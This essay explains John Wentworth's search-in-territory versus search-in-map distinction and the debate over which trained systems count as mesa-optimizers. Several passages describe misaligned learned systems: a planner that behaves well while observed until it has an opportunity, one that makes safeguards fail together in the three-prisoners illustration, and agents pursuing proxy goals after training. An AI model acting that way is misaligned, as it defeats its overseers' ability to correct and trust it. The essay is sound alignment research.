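# Search-in-Territory and Search-in-Map: John Wentworth's Distinction and the Debate over Mesa-Optimizers

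## What Wentworth's distinction says

Search-in-territory and search-in-map are two kinds of optimization. In search-in-map, the options compared are items in a model, such as the routes on a street map, while in search-in-territory they are things in the world itself. The terms come from John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), a short post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people discuss AI and its safety. Wentworth's examples of search-in-map are the pathfinder in Google Maps, a person making a plan and the algorithms behind Amazon's logistics. His examples of search-in-territory are a thermostat, a heat-seeking missile and water running downhill.

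Wentworth uses "optimization" broadly, for anything that steers some part of the world into a smaller set of states, so the word covers all six. The route finder and the thermostat both do this, but they differ in where the alternatives are. Google Maps can compare dozens of routes across a city without anyone driving them. A thermostat works only on the room itself, switching the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, with no list of possible temperatures to search.

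On LessWrong, "map" commonly means a description and "territory" means the thing it describes. The LessWrong essay *the map is part of the territory* calls the difference between them the community's headline metaphor. In this sense, a spreadsheet of rocks' weights is a map of the rock pile, and a pattern of activity inside a neural network could be a map of a chessboard if it kept track of the pieces.

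The post does not mention mesa-optimizers, but it is connected to them through the essay it answers. Programmers choose a measure of success for a neural network instead of writing its behaviour by hand. A training process, usually some form of gradient descent, then adjusts the network's internal numbers little by little to improve its score, so training is itself a form of optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training process the base optimizer and asks whether it might produce a network that is also an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. By the paper's definition, an optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water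 in but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The safety worry is that nobody writes the mesa-optimizer's objective. Training finds one that scores well on the training examples, but that objective may differ from the intended one in other situations.

Abram Demski responded to that work in *Selection vs Control* (2019), objecting that the definition excluded systems that steer towards an outcome without trying alternatives. In reply to Demski, Wentworth proposed that it is usually better to distinguish between map and territory.

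Three questions about a system are easy to confuse: whether it contains a map, whether it compares options on that map, and whether it represents the objective it uses to compare them. A printed atlas contains maps but doesn't search them. A route finder whose program contains a road network and an instruction to minimise travel time has all three features.

### The rock pile

Wentworth's example uses a big pile of rocks and a reference weight. The task is to find the heaviest rock that is no heavier than the reference.

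Suppose the only instrument is an old-fashioned balance, which shows which of two things is heavier and nothing else. The searcher pulls the rocks out one at a time and does this with each:

1. Put the rock against the reference weight. If the rock is heavier, throw it away and take the next one.
2. Otherwise, put it against the best rock so far. If the new rock is heavier, it becomes the best.

When the pile runs out, the best rock is sitting there. The searcher has never learned the mass of anything.

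The searcher could instead use a scale that gives a reading in grams, weigh the reference and every rock, and type the masses into a spreadsheet. The searcher then goes down the column, skipping any mass larger than the reference mass. Each remaining mass is compared with the best so far, and the larger is kept. This is the same procedure with numbers in place of rocks, except that at the end somebody has to go back to the pile and find the rock that belongs to the winning row.

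So the same algorithm can be used for both methods, and Wentworth's distinction cannot be between algorithms. In practice, what people call search algorithms tend to run on maps and what they call controllers tend to run on the territory, but either can often replace the other.

Wentworth's post gives no figures for the example, so the ones here are only an illustration. With 100 rocks, the balance method compares every rock with the reference weight, and compares each rock that passes, after the first, with the best so far. That takes at most 199 comparisons, and a new reference weight means starting again. The spreadsheet method requires weighing all 100 rocks once, plus one weighing for each new reference weight. Suppose a weighing takes as much effort as five comparisons, and reading the spreadsheet takes none. The first task then takes the effort of 505 comparisons with the spreadsheet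 and at most 199 with the balance. After three tasks, the totals are 515 for the spreadsheet and at most 597 for the balance, and from then on the spreadsheet's total stays below the balance's worst case.

The crossing point depends on the assumptions. If most of the rocks are too heavy, the balance needs little more than 100 comparisons per task, and the spreadsheet pulls ahead only at the sixth task (530 against 600). If a weighing takes as much work as twenty comparisons, the spreadsheet needs twelve tasks to beat even the balance's worst case.

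A map can be made without the scale. Wentworth writes that somebody with only a balance would have to compare all pairs of rocks in advance, which takes on the order of n² comparisons for n rocks. Two commenters pointed out that fewer are enough. Weight is transitive, so if rock A outweighs rock B and B outweighs C, nobody needs to compare A with C. The mapmaker can build a ranked list by comparing each new rock first with the middle rock of the list, then with the middle rock of the remaining half, and so on. The number of comparisons then grows as n log n. For 100 rocks it is at most 573, compared with 4,950 for all pairs. Placing each new reference weight in the list takes at most 7 more.

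| Tasks so far | Balance, no record | Scale and spreadsheet | Balance and ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 505 | 580 |
| 2 | 398 | 510 | 587 |
| 3 | 597 | 515 | 594 |
| 10 | 1,990 | 550 | 643 |

*Running cost in balance comparisons for 100 rocks, worst case, with one weighing counted as five comparisons.*

The ranked list roughly breaks even at the third task. It is a poorer map than the spreadsheet because it records the order of the rocks but not their masses. It can be used to find the heaviest or lightest rock, but it doesn't help in choosing a set of rocks that together weigh ten kilos. The last 7 comparisons also weigh the reference against actual rocks, so the method already combines search-in-map with search-in-territory, using the list to choose which rock to try next and the balance to test it.

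### What each method gains

The figures support Wentworth's view that the main advantage of a map is that its maker can gather information before knowing what it will be used for. Someone can weigh the rocks before the reference weight turns up, or before anybody has said what the task is, and then use the same spreadsheet for many problems. Surveying a city takes a lot of work, and a person who wanted a single shortest path might do better to go out and measure a few candidate routes. But once the street map exists, any number of people can use it for any number of journeys.

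A map's owner can also arrange it at will, using sorted lists and indexes to make later searches faster. To some extent this works in the territory too, since somebody could line up the rocks by weight while waiting for the reference. Wentworth allows for this, but it takes a good deal of control over the rocks, and nobody has that kind of control over the streets of a city. Rocks can also lie in only one order at a time, whereas a spreadsheet can have one index by mass and another by colour.

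The advantage of search-in-territory is that it requires fewer assumptions. The balance method depends only on the balance being accurate, while the spreadsheet method can fail if the scale drifts out of calibration during the weighing, the readings are too coarse to separate two similar rocks, the file becomes corrupted, or the searcher picks the wrong rock from the pile afterward. Wentworth sees the same advantage in feedback controllers, many of which work well even when their designer's model of the system is slightly wrong.

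Which method is better depends on the task. Searching the territory is better for a one-off task when trials are easy to run, while searching a map is better when there will be many tasks and nobody yet knows what they will be. Wentworth suggests that this is why search on a map feels more powerful and more agent-like.

### Objections from the comments

One commenter on the post doubted that there was a distinction to make, since the spreadsheet is a physical thing too. In both methods, the commenter argued, information about mass is somewhere in the world, either in the rocks or in an auxiliary system, and feeling that these are two separate realms is a kind of dualism. *the map is part of the territory* makes a similar objection to the metaphor in general, that it leaves the thinker somewhere between a real world outside and representations inside.

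The distinction holds even if maps are physical too, because a row in the spreadsheet represents a rock. The row can be wrong about the rock, and one can copy, sort or delete rows without moving any rocks. Both the advantages and the extra errors of search-in-map come from this separation, not from what maps are made of. Wentworth seems to take for granted that maps are physical, since he ends the post by asking how one would recognise a map embedded in the territory, or a search algorithm running on it. Anyone looking inside a neural network faces exactly this difficulty, because everything there is a physical state of some chip.

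Other readers thought the difference was one of degree. The person with the balance also carries information, at least the memory of which rock is best and where it is, and the spreadsheet just passes the information through more stages. Another commenter, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, suggested that even a thermostat is doing search-in-map, on a map so abstract that it leaves out nearly everything. The device distinguishes two states and has one action, which is why it could be wired to control the water level in a tub or the speed of a car instead.

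The distinction is a matter of degree, and a practical measure of it is how much of the task a searcher could still do if the rocks were taken away after the measuring. A searcher with the full spreadsheet could still identify the right row for any reference of known mass, while one with only the balance could not begin. A half-finished spreadsheet falls in between. One commenter thought that all human search is really on a map in the brain, but still wanted to distinguish storing information in a legible form from acquiring it afresh each time. Even if the thermostat's temperature reading counts as a very small map, the thermostat does not search that map, because it compares no options there.

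A more damaging objection is that building a map before knowing the task still requires a guess about what sort of task it will be. Suppose the task turns out to be finding the most beautiful rock, on some definition of beauty that has nothing to do with weight. The spreadsheet is then useless, and the mapmaker has done 100 weighings for nothing. The balance is no use for judging beauty either, but its owner has done no work in advance and can simply look at the rocks. This narrows Wentworth's claim without overturning it, because a map is still reusable across the tasks that depend on what somebody recorded. How much to record is then an ordinary economic question. One commenter, a software engineer, had faced it at work for years when deciding how many indexes to prepare, of what and at what resolution, without knowing which queries would come.

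David Manheim, who had already written about Demski's essay, commented that most optimization alternates between the model and the world, and that the post leaves out what governs the alternation, which is the cost of each trial. *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (Manheim, 2019) uses the example of rockets. An engineer could in theory build and launch every candidate rocket to see whether it fails, but rockets are expensive, so engineers search on a proxy model instead. Because testing rockets is more expensive than comparing rocks, the sensible mixture of map and territory differs between them. The distinction still holds if one applies it to the steps of a project rather than to the project as a whole: a simulation run is search on a map, and a test launch is a trial in the territory. Manheim also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on real trials. A rocket may do well in every test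 and then fail in conditions nobody tried, because its designers cut weight without noticing that they were weakening the structure.

The best test case in the comments is a missile that steers by GPS until it is roughly where its target should be, then uses sensors to find the target precisely. The commenter who raised it also offered a partial answer, that this is arguably just search-in-map followed by search-in-territory. That answer is right about where the information comes from. While steering by GPS, the missile relies on stored coordinates and will fly to the wrong place if the target has moved, a mistake that only a map makes possible. Once it switches to sensors, it responds to the target itself.

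A system can have a map without searching it. A missile that turns towards its stored coordinates by a fixed formula doesn't compare flight paths. Demski is unsure how real missiles work, but guesses in *Selection vs Control* that they are like this, and that they may keep a simple model of where the target is but plan by formula rather than by search. If so, the GPS stretch uses a map with an objective marked on it, but involves no search-in-map. It would become search-in-map if the onboard computer compared several paths and picked the best. The commenter's other example is closer to this. A person picks a route through town on a phone and then looks around for the exact spot, checking both the phone and the surroundings throughout to avoid walking past it.

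The post does not fully answer the complaint that Wentworth never explains what "search" means. He puts both the person trying one rock after another on a balance and water running downhill on the territory side, although the water does not try anything. The commenter who raised this felt that describing maps in terms of "search algorithms" and the territory in terms of "controllers" only sent the reader back to Demski's distinction. The rock example is clear because it has options, and one can ask whether they are rocks or rows. With a thermostat or a stream, there probably are no options to locate, and a trained network might turn out to be more like a thermostat than like either way of sorting rocks.

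## Which systems count as mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* counts a system as a mesa-optimizer only if it searches and was produced by another optimizer. A trained network that worked like an elaborate thermostat would not qualify, however well it steered, because it would not search. A chess program that people wrote by hand is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer. The paper introduced the term to replace "optimization daemons", a phrase from earlier debates about humans and evolution, partly because that phrase made the system sound like a person.

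### Why the 2019 authors required search

Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, gave a reason for the restriction in a reply to Demski (Alignment Forum, *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). A selector given a very unfamiliar input will still pick whatever scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to fail. For example, a route finder can handle a new city if it has the street map. But a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will turn on the cooling when the room is cold and make it colder.

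This matters for safety because a system that merely breaks in new situations is usually less dangerous than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. But Mikulik had "fairly low confidence" in the argument. A system might behave coherently across a wide range of situations without any selection inside it, and the harm comes from the behaviour. Mikulik and his coauthors had wanted a definition based on behaviour alone but could not find one.

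Mikulik's other reason was more practical. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, puts every system it trains in the role of a controller. If all controllers counted as optimizers, it would be hard to talk about a trained agent that was not an optimizer.

### Demski's controllers

Demski's standard example of selection is simulated annealing, a computer method that constructs a candidate solution, scores it and tries again, often thousands of times. Only the final answer matters, and trying one candidate doesn't make another better or worse. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path. Each turn changes which paths are still open to it.

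*Selection vs Control* then uses a series of systems to show what the 2019 definition leaves out. A bottle cap has no sensors and no significant moving parts, and nobody objects to excluding it. A thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a rule for correcting the temperature. Real thermostats store the target temperature, but one could build a similar device with so many sensors and switches that no single part contained the target. Demski thinks plants are like this. They have no apparent stored target, yet they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, and the definition excludes them along with the bottle cap.

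The guided missile is harder to classify. If it steers by formula, as Demski guesses, it has a world model and an objective represented in that model, but it does not qualify as a mesa-optimizer because it never compares possible courses. The chess program does qualify, because it chooses each move by examining many alternatives, even though it is a controller when seen from outside, since it plays one game and every move counts. Putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a powerful one. Demski agrees that the result looks like an agent, but suspects that systems become agent-like before they reach this point.

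Demski never found an exact line between selection and control. One candidate was whether earlier choices affect later ones, but the multi-armed bandit problem counts against it. In this problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Pulling one lever doesn't change the odds on the others, yet Demski still calls this control because the gambler has to keep every loss made while learning. Another candidate was whether only the end result matters, but evolution is selection even though every generation has to survive. Demski came to suspect that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, an idea Mikulik liked.

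The list does not rank control as inferior to search. One commenter with experience of control systems argued that people search only when they don't yet know what to do. To heat a jacuzzi from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit, they can simply leave the heater on until the water is hot enough, without trying out patterns of switching it on and off. Demski answered that search is most useful in chess, where the rules are perfectly known. Both points hold, because knowing the rules of chess does not provide a formula for the best move.

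Demski and Mikulik disagreed mainly about how much a formula can do. Demski thought that controllers like the missile might be fairly simple, so training might find them. They would also use little computation when running, so a safety method that limited computation to prevent internal search could miss them. Mikulik doubted that such controllers could handle complex tasks, such as a missile that had to choose its own target and evade countermeasures. Mikulik also mentioned evidence against this view. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, did well without any search built into their design. They might have been searching internally, though Mikulik doubted it. Demski replied by asking whether a sophisticated algorithm such as the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into frequencies, should count as search, but neither had a definition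 that settled the question.

### Controllers that learn

*matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020) started a discussion of reinforcement-learning agents that seemed to keep learning after training stopped. Researchers froze the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the agents still got better at a new task as they worked on it. What they learned had to be stored in the network's changing activity. A commenter pointed out that none of this showed the agents were searching, and Demski responded in August 2020 by dividing mesa-optimizers into mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers.

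Demski worried that a mesa-controller that learns, even though it does not plan, can adapt to situations its training never covered and produce new and clever behaviour. If so, Mikulik's reason for setting controllers aside is weaker, because such a controller would not necessarily fail on unfamiliar inputs.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, thought the experiments were close to no evidence that the weights encoded a search algorithm. The tasks were bandit problems, and the agents tried the levers for a while and then stayed with the best one. Any good player has to use the payouts to find that lever, just as a network playing Pong has to use the ball's position. Demski largely accepted the criticism and changed "significant evidence" to a small amount, but he still ended up expecting more trouble from trained systems than before.

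Demski had been moved by a thought about where learning begins. Suppose a network predicts the weather in a place where rain always lasts two days. It can learn that rule in training and apply it. If wet spells vary in length, and the chance of more rain rises with each wet day, its forecasts will improve during a wet spell even though its weights are fixed. If the pattern itself keeps changing, the network has to work out the current pattern from recent days, which is something like general learning. There is no clear point where a good model of the weather becomes a learner. But the difference matters at the extremes, because training tightly constrains a system that only recognises tasks it met there, while a system that learns new tasks as it goes has more room to pursue something else, and to do it well.

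### Where the options are

Wentworth proposed asking where a system's options are instead of whether it selects or controls. He argued that counterfactuals, the things that could have happened but didn't, exist only in a model. A room has one temperature at a time, so to say that its thermostat hit a small target among many possible temperatures, somebody has to describe the other temperatures, and the thermostat does not. Demski had noticed the same difficulty when trying to measure how strongly a controller optimizes, and had remarked that when a controller contains a search, the distinction between selection and control is one of map and territory. The search picks the best option in the model, while the controller succeeds or fails in the world.

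A comment on *Selection vs Control* describes the difference between selection and control as one of "type signature", a programming term for the kinds of input and output a procedure has. Selection sets the values of variables in a model, and control changes things in the environment. Each can also produce the other. A person, who is a selector, can build a thermostat, and reinforcement learning, which the commenter classes as control, can produce a network that selects. This creates a problem for comparing a trained system's objective with the one used to train it. If either the system or the training process has no world model, it has no variables to match with the other's.

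The claim about counterfactuals is too strong for the rock pile, where all the options are real rocks, but it holds much better for actions. A chess player can make only one move on a given turn, so the player can compare it with other moves only in a model, unless the position can be replayed. Similarly, a network that has to choose an action before seeing any result can compare actions only by comparing representations of them. A mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense will therefore nearly always be doing search-in-map.

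The different dividing lines do not sort systems in the same way:

| System | Does it compare options? | Where are they? | Does it have a world model? | Does the 2019 definition of an optimizer apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | – | No | No |
| Missile steering by formula from a world model | No | – | Yes | No |
| Evolution | Yes | In the world, as living things | No | Doubtful |
| Picking rocks with a balance | Yes | In the world, as rocks | No | Only if the rocks are part of the system |
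| Chess program | Yes | In a model of the game | Yes | Yes |

Evolution is selection without a map. Its options are organisms, and the only test of an organism is whether it leaves descendants. This counts as selection because many variants are alive at once and some leave more descendants than others, which is a comparison between options that exist. Some commenters thought evolution was closer to control, since each generation limits what the next can be and a species cannot start again. Wentworth adds that it feels natural to imagine evolution searching all possible DNA sequences, when it has sampled only a small part of them. The entry in the last column is doubtful because no part of evolution represents fitness. This is a little awkward for the definition, because discussions of mesa-optimizers often use evolution as their example of a base optimizer.

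The missile is the reverse case because it has a map but does not search it. Finding a world model inside a trained network would therefore not show that the network was a mesa-optimizer. In *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026), Raymond Douglas suggests distinguishing behaviour guided by predictions about how to achieve an outcome from behaviour selected because it achieved the outcome. A missile that aims for where its model predicts the target will be is predictive, like the chess program, although the 2019 definition separates them. Douglas allows that many systems are a mixture. Any trained network's behaviour is at least partly selective, since training selected it whether or not the network also makes predictions.

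### Judging an optimizer from outside

Adam Shimi, commenting on Demski's essay, preferred to contrast what happens inside a system with what it does to its surroundings. Shimi used search to describe the inside and borrowed a definition from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* to describe the outside. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A heated room with a thermostat qualifies because its temperature returns to the target after somebody opens a window, which can be observed without looking inside the thermostat.

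Shimi thought that systems that search were a subset of Flint's optimizing systems. Another commenter objected that a search can work well even when its map is wrong. A route finder with an out-of-date map may find the shortest route on that map and send the driver to a bridge that no longer exists. Shimi answered that the program's own variables still move reliably towards a solution, so the computer is an optimizing system even if the car is not. The commenter replied with the example of a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation, which gives the answer directly, without a series of improving guesses.

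Shimi did not think this was fatal, since the computer still passes through a series of physical states, but complained separately that Flint does not say how much smaller the target set must be. If leaving out a single possible state were enough, almost anything would be an optimizing system. The definition is still useful for plants and thermostats, where the tendency is obvious. But it cannot show whether a network searches, because a searcher and a well-tuned controller can produce the same tendency.

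### Harm without search

Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that the definition misses cases that ought to worry people. His example is an agent in a maze that is rewarded for opening chests and needs keys to open them. If keys are scarce during training, going to the nearest key is a good way to earn the reward, and a simple network may learn only to follow a wall until a key comes into view and then move towards it. In a maze with many keys and few chests, the agent may go on collecting keys it has no use for, and so be good at the wrong task without doing any internal search.

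Barnett wanted to talk about "malign generalization" instead, a phrase taken from Hjalmar Wijk. It means that a system trained for one outcome brings about another in use, one so bad that people would rather the system had failed completely. The key collector is only a toy illustration, since a surplus of keys would harm nobody. One commenter asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without a mesa-optimizer, and Barnett admitted not having argued the point adequately. An example from January 2020 was a lunar lander that had learned to steer by the red ground of its training pads and would follow red ground elsewhere. Its heuristic clearly goes wrong, but an ordinary failure could also end in a crash.

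Barnett's other argument concerned humans, the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, with evolution as the base optimizer. Barnett thought that a person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most and relies mostly on habit and rules of thumb, and doubted that the brain contains an explicit objective. If humans are dangerous without meeting the definition, a system doesn't have to meet it to be dangerous. Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, reserved the term for systems that mechanically carry out a search. In an exchange with Mikulik, Hubinger said that humans probably do count, though not as a central case, and that a bag of heuristics probably does not unless the heuristics guide some kind of planning.

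A commenter on Barnett's post had a good answer to the argument about people, using three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol reads and socialises, and would walk out only if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on an escape plan for one. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which works 90 percent of the time. If the layers fail independently, Carol has one chance in 100,000 of finding them all down at once. Bob will try to make them fail together. A prison architect should therefore treat Bob like Alice, even though he spends most of his day like Carol. So it doesn't matter much that most human behaviour is habit if some small part of it is planning for the wrong goal.

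### Mechanism or outcome

Shah distinguished three levels of concern. The broadest covers any way a system might generalize badly. The middle level covers systems that can sensibly be described as pursuing a goal different from the one used in training. The most specific covers systems that contain an explicit search algorithm, a world model and an objective. Shah wanted people to worry about the middle level, and feared that readers of the 2019 paper would design their safety methods for the most specific one. Shah also thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense.

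Mikulik came to mostly agree with this view and was willing to drop the claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers. Mikulik still wanted to keep the claim that a trained system's own goals generally differ from its reward, however goals are described. But Mikulik thought that talking only about bad generalization would go too far, because it leaves out goals and gives researchers little structure to work with.

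The remaining disagreement is about whether search makes a system more dangerous than its behaviour in training would suggest. There is a fair case that it does, because a planner can notice that it is being observed and behave well until it has an opportunity, and it can make safeguards fail together, as Bob does. Demski thought that a controller might also be severely misaligned, but that it would not explicitly plan a betrayal. But Demski also pointed out that a circuit could make the same choices as a searcher without searching, by storing the results, and that this would be "exactly as concerning". A definition that treated only the searcher as dangerous would therefore not help the people whom the circuit harmed.

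Someone who thinks the mechanism matters will look inside the network for a world model, a process that uses it to compare options, and an objective that ranks them. One reply to Barnett argued that if dangerous systems do search, researchers might be able to separate these parts and deal with each one. Barnett warned that a method for reading out the objective will be much harder to use if the network has no clean objective.

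Someone who thinks the outcome matters will look for situations where the intended goal and a likely substitute call for different actions. For the maze, Barnett suggested writing two programs by hand, one that is best at collecting keys and one that is best at opening chests, and seeing which the trained agent resembles. This works whether or not the agent searches, but it covers only the mazes that somebody thought to build. Knowing whether the agent chooses its moves by an objective would help a great deal in predicting what it would do in other mazes, but finding that out requires examining its internals.

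## Whether training should favour maps and search

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, Wentworth describes the advantage of a reusable map as "maps generalize". He connects this to a theorem he had fixed a few months earlier, about when a system that controls something must contain a model of it. If a theorem like that applied to neural networks, people could expect networks to contain maps even before looking inside them. They would still need to find out whether the networks search those maps.

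### The Good Regulator Theorem

The original theorem is from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady. Suppose S is the weather, R is the heating setting the regulator chooses, and Z is the resulting room temperature. A good regulator makes Z as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measured unpredictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome never varies.

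Suppose in one kind of weather the regulator sometimes chooses a setting that gives 20 degrees and sometimes one that gives 21. It could make the temperature Z more predictable by always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single temperature for each state of the weather. If several settings produce that temperature, choosing among them at random adds needless complexity. Without this randomness, the setting R is a fixed function of the weather S, which Conant and Ashby called a model.

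Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) says the original theorem's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he had seen. The regulator in the proof observes the system's state, S, directly, so a device that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model, as would one that did the same thing in every state. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a heater that reliably kept the room at 60 degrees would meet it.

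Wentworth first replaced entropy with expected utility and let the regulator see only some evidence, X, about S. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had worked out the probability of each state given X and thrown the rest of X away. Wentworth was unsure whether this also held for entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version that does. But acting as if one had calculated the probabilities is not the same as calculating them. To show that a regulator must hold a model inside it, Wentworth split its information into two parts:

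- X is what the regulator observes first.
- M is what it keeps from X.
- Y arrives later and determines which "game" the regulator has to play.
- R is its action, which it chooses using only M and Y.
- S is the state of the world, and the outcome Z depends on R, S and Y.

The theorem has four conditions. The regulator makes optimal decisions. It has to keep information from the first stage until the second. Storing information takes resources, so M contains as little as possible. And the games are varied enough that, whenever two observations imply different probabilities for S, the optimal play differs in at least one game. To simplify the proof, Wentworth also assumes a single optimal strategy.

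Under these conditions, M is the same for two observations exactly when they imply the same probabilities for S. If the probabilities differ, the best play differs in some game, and a regulator that stored the two observations identically would do worse in that game. If the probabilities are the same, so is the best play in every game, and storing the observations differently would waste space.

Suppose somebody glances at a marble, which is red or blue and large or small, and must later answer a question about it. If the question is always about colour, M needs only two values. If it may be about colour or size, M needs four, one for each kind of marble. M should still leave out the lighting in the room, which doesn't affect either answer.

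Now suppose the light is poor, so that some glances make red 90 percent likely and others only 60 percent. A player who only has to name the likelier colour will say red either way and needn't remember which kind of glance it was. But another game lets the player decline to answer, and gives one point for a right answer but takes away three for a wrong one. Answering gains 0.6 points on average at 90 percent and loses 0.6 at 60 percent, so M now has to distinguish the two cases.

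The theorem determines which cases M distinguishes, but not how M represents them. In the first marble example, M could be a note of the marble's colour and size or a list of two prepared answers. Both would contain the same information, and the list could be used without any search. A trained network also only roughly meets the theorem's conditions. Its training data can stand for X, its weights for M and a new input for Y, but training does not find the optimal network or store the least possible information.

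The usual objection to Conant and Ashby's title is that simple devices regulate well with no apparent model. A room thermostat has no information about the weather or the insulation. It measures the temperature it controls, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator observes the disturbance. Wentworth's version of the theorem does not apply to the thermostat either, because the thermostat has only one task and can take a new reading at any time.

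Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, answered the objection by changing what counts as a model. An observer decides which combined states of an agent and its environment are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable states that the pair never leaves once in it. The observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently as sensor readings arrive. This works for every good regulator, but the beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain the apparent counterexamples. Their theorem covers more systems than Wentworth's but is less helpful for finding a map in a network, because it doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a route finder.

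### Agents that can pursue many goals

A stronger result comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They considered agents that accept goals such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", in a world with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. They assumed that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They then proved that the agent's choices alone are enough to estimate p, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most:

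√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability when a robot pushes it. An experimenter lets the robot choose between two goals for a series of pushes, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these, and a competent robot will pick the more likely one. By raising k and noting where the robot switches, the experimenter can estimate how often the door opens. If it opens 70 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points for goals of 101 steps, and about 2 for goals of 1,001.

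The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues showed that such an agent can be optimal at every goal about the next state even though its choices contain no information about these probabilities. They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

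*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. Randomness makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent still needs one. The extended theorem also requires competence at far fewer goals than the original.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, objected that no realistic agent is competent at everything. Completing a task on a website may depend on one step, such as logging in, and an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of parts of the site it never uses. They proved that, for any fixed standard, an imperfect agent that chooses actions using only the current state and the goal will fall below that standard on some sufficiently long goal. The proof doesn't cover agents that remember earlier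 steps, and lacking that memory is a serious handicap on long goals. They instead test an agent's model one transition at a time. This test requires knowing the true probability in advance, so it can check an agent's map but can't replace measuring the world directly.

None of this shows that the agent searches its map. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could pass their test by looking up each move in an enormous table that lists the right one for every goal and history. But such a table is impractical because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. The agent therefore needs a more compact way to produce the right moves, and search is one candidate.

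### The case for general-purpose search

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training favours simple solutions and that a search can be a compressed form of the behaviour it produces. For example, a chess program that looks ahead can be much shorter than a book of good openings. Wentworth developed this argument in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), after finding that people meant very different things by "search". Wentworth meant a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it.

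Many sceptics imagined a process that generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones, which would be too slow to be practical on large problems. Wentworth pointed out that people rarely plan this way. Someone busy who needs groceries will first look for a free hour, because time is the tightest constraint, and then choose a shop near where they will be. If they are buying frozen food, they will pick an hour just before going home. This rules out most possible plans without considering them individually.

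Standard route-finding programs are similar. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, the A* algorithm finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide which to extend. Such estimates are called heuristics, and Wentworth gave two reasons why each new task might not require new ones. First, one can generate a heuristic by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If a maze had no walls, the solution would be a straight line, and the length of that line helps in searching the real maze. Second, heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, it makes sense to look for a free hour first when planning either a trip to the cinema or a trip to buy groceries.

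Wentworth expects training on varied tasks to favour a few general parts over many specialised ones. If a solution needs fewer of the network's weights, the others can vary freely, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. Search also breaks problems into smaller problems, each with its own goal, so even a system with one final goal benefits from a search that can pursue other goals. A commenter added that agents keep encountering problems they could not have memorised, and Wentworth agreed that he had left out an important point.

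If networks do contain such a process, researchers might be able to find where the goal enters and replace it with one they have chosen. They would then not have to rely on training to produce the right objective. They would still have to decide which goal to use, and to replace the final goal while leaving the search free to set its own subgoals. The replacement could also fail if the heuristics worked only for the old goal.

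The proposal also complicates the question of whether the network represents its objective. A search that accepts any goal has no objective of its own. If the network has a mesa-objective, it is in whatever part gives the search its final goal, and that part might be a set of entangled habits with no represented goal to replace.

### What search costs

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) disputes the argument from compactness. A short program can take a very long time to run. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it repeatedly until it is in order. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, by contrast, works with a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 sequential steps of a hundred million multiplications and additions each, and adjusts the weights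 to get the best results from it. Computation used to compare options can't be used to produce a better direct answer.

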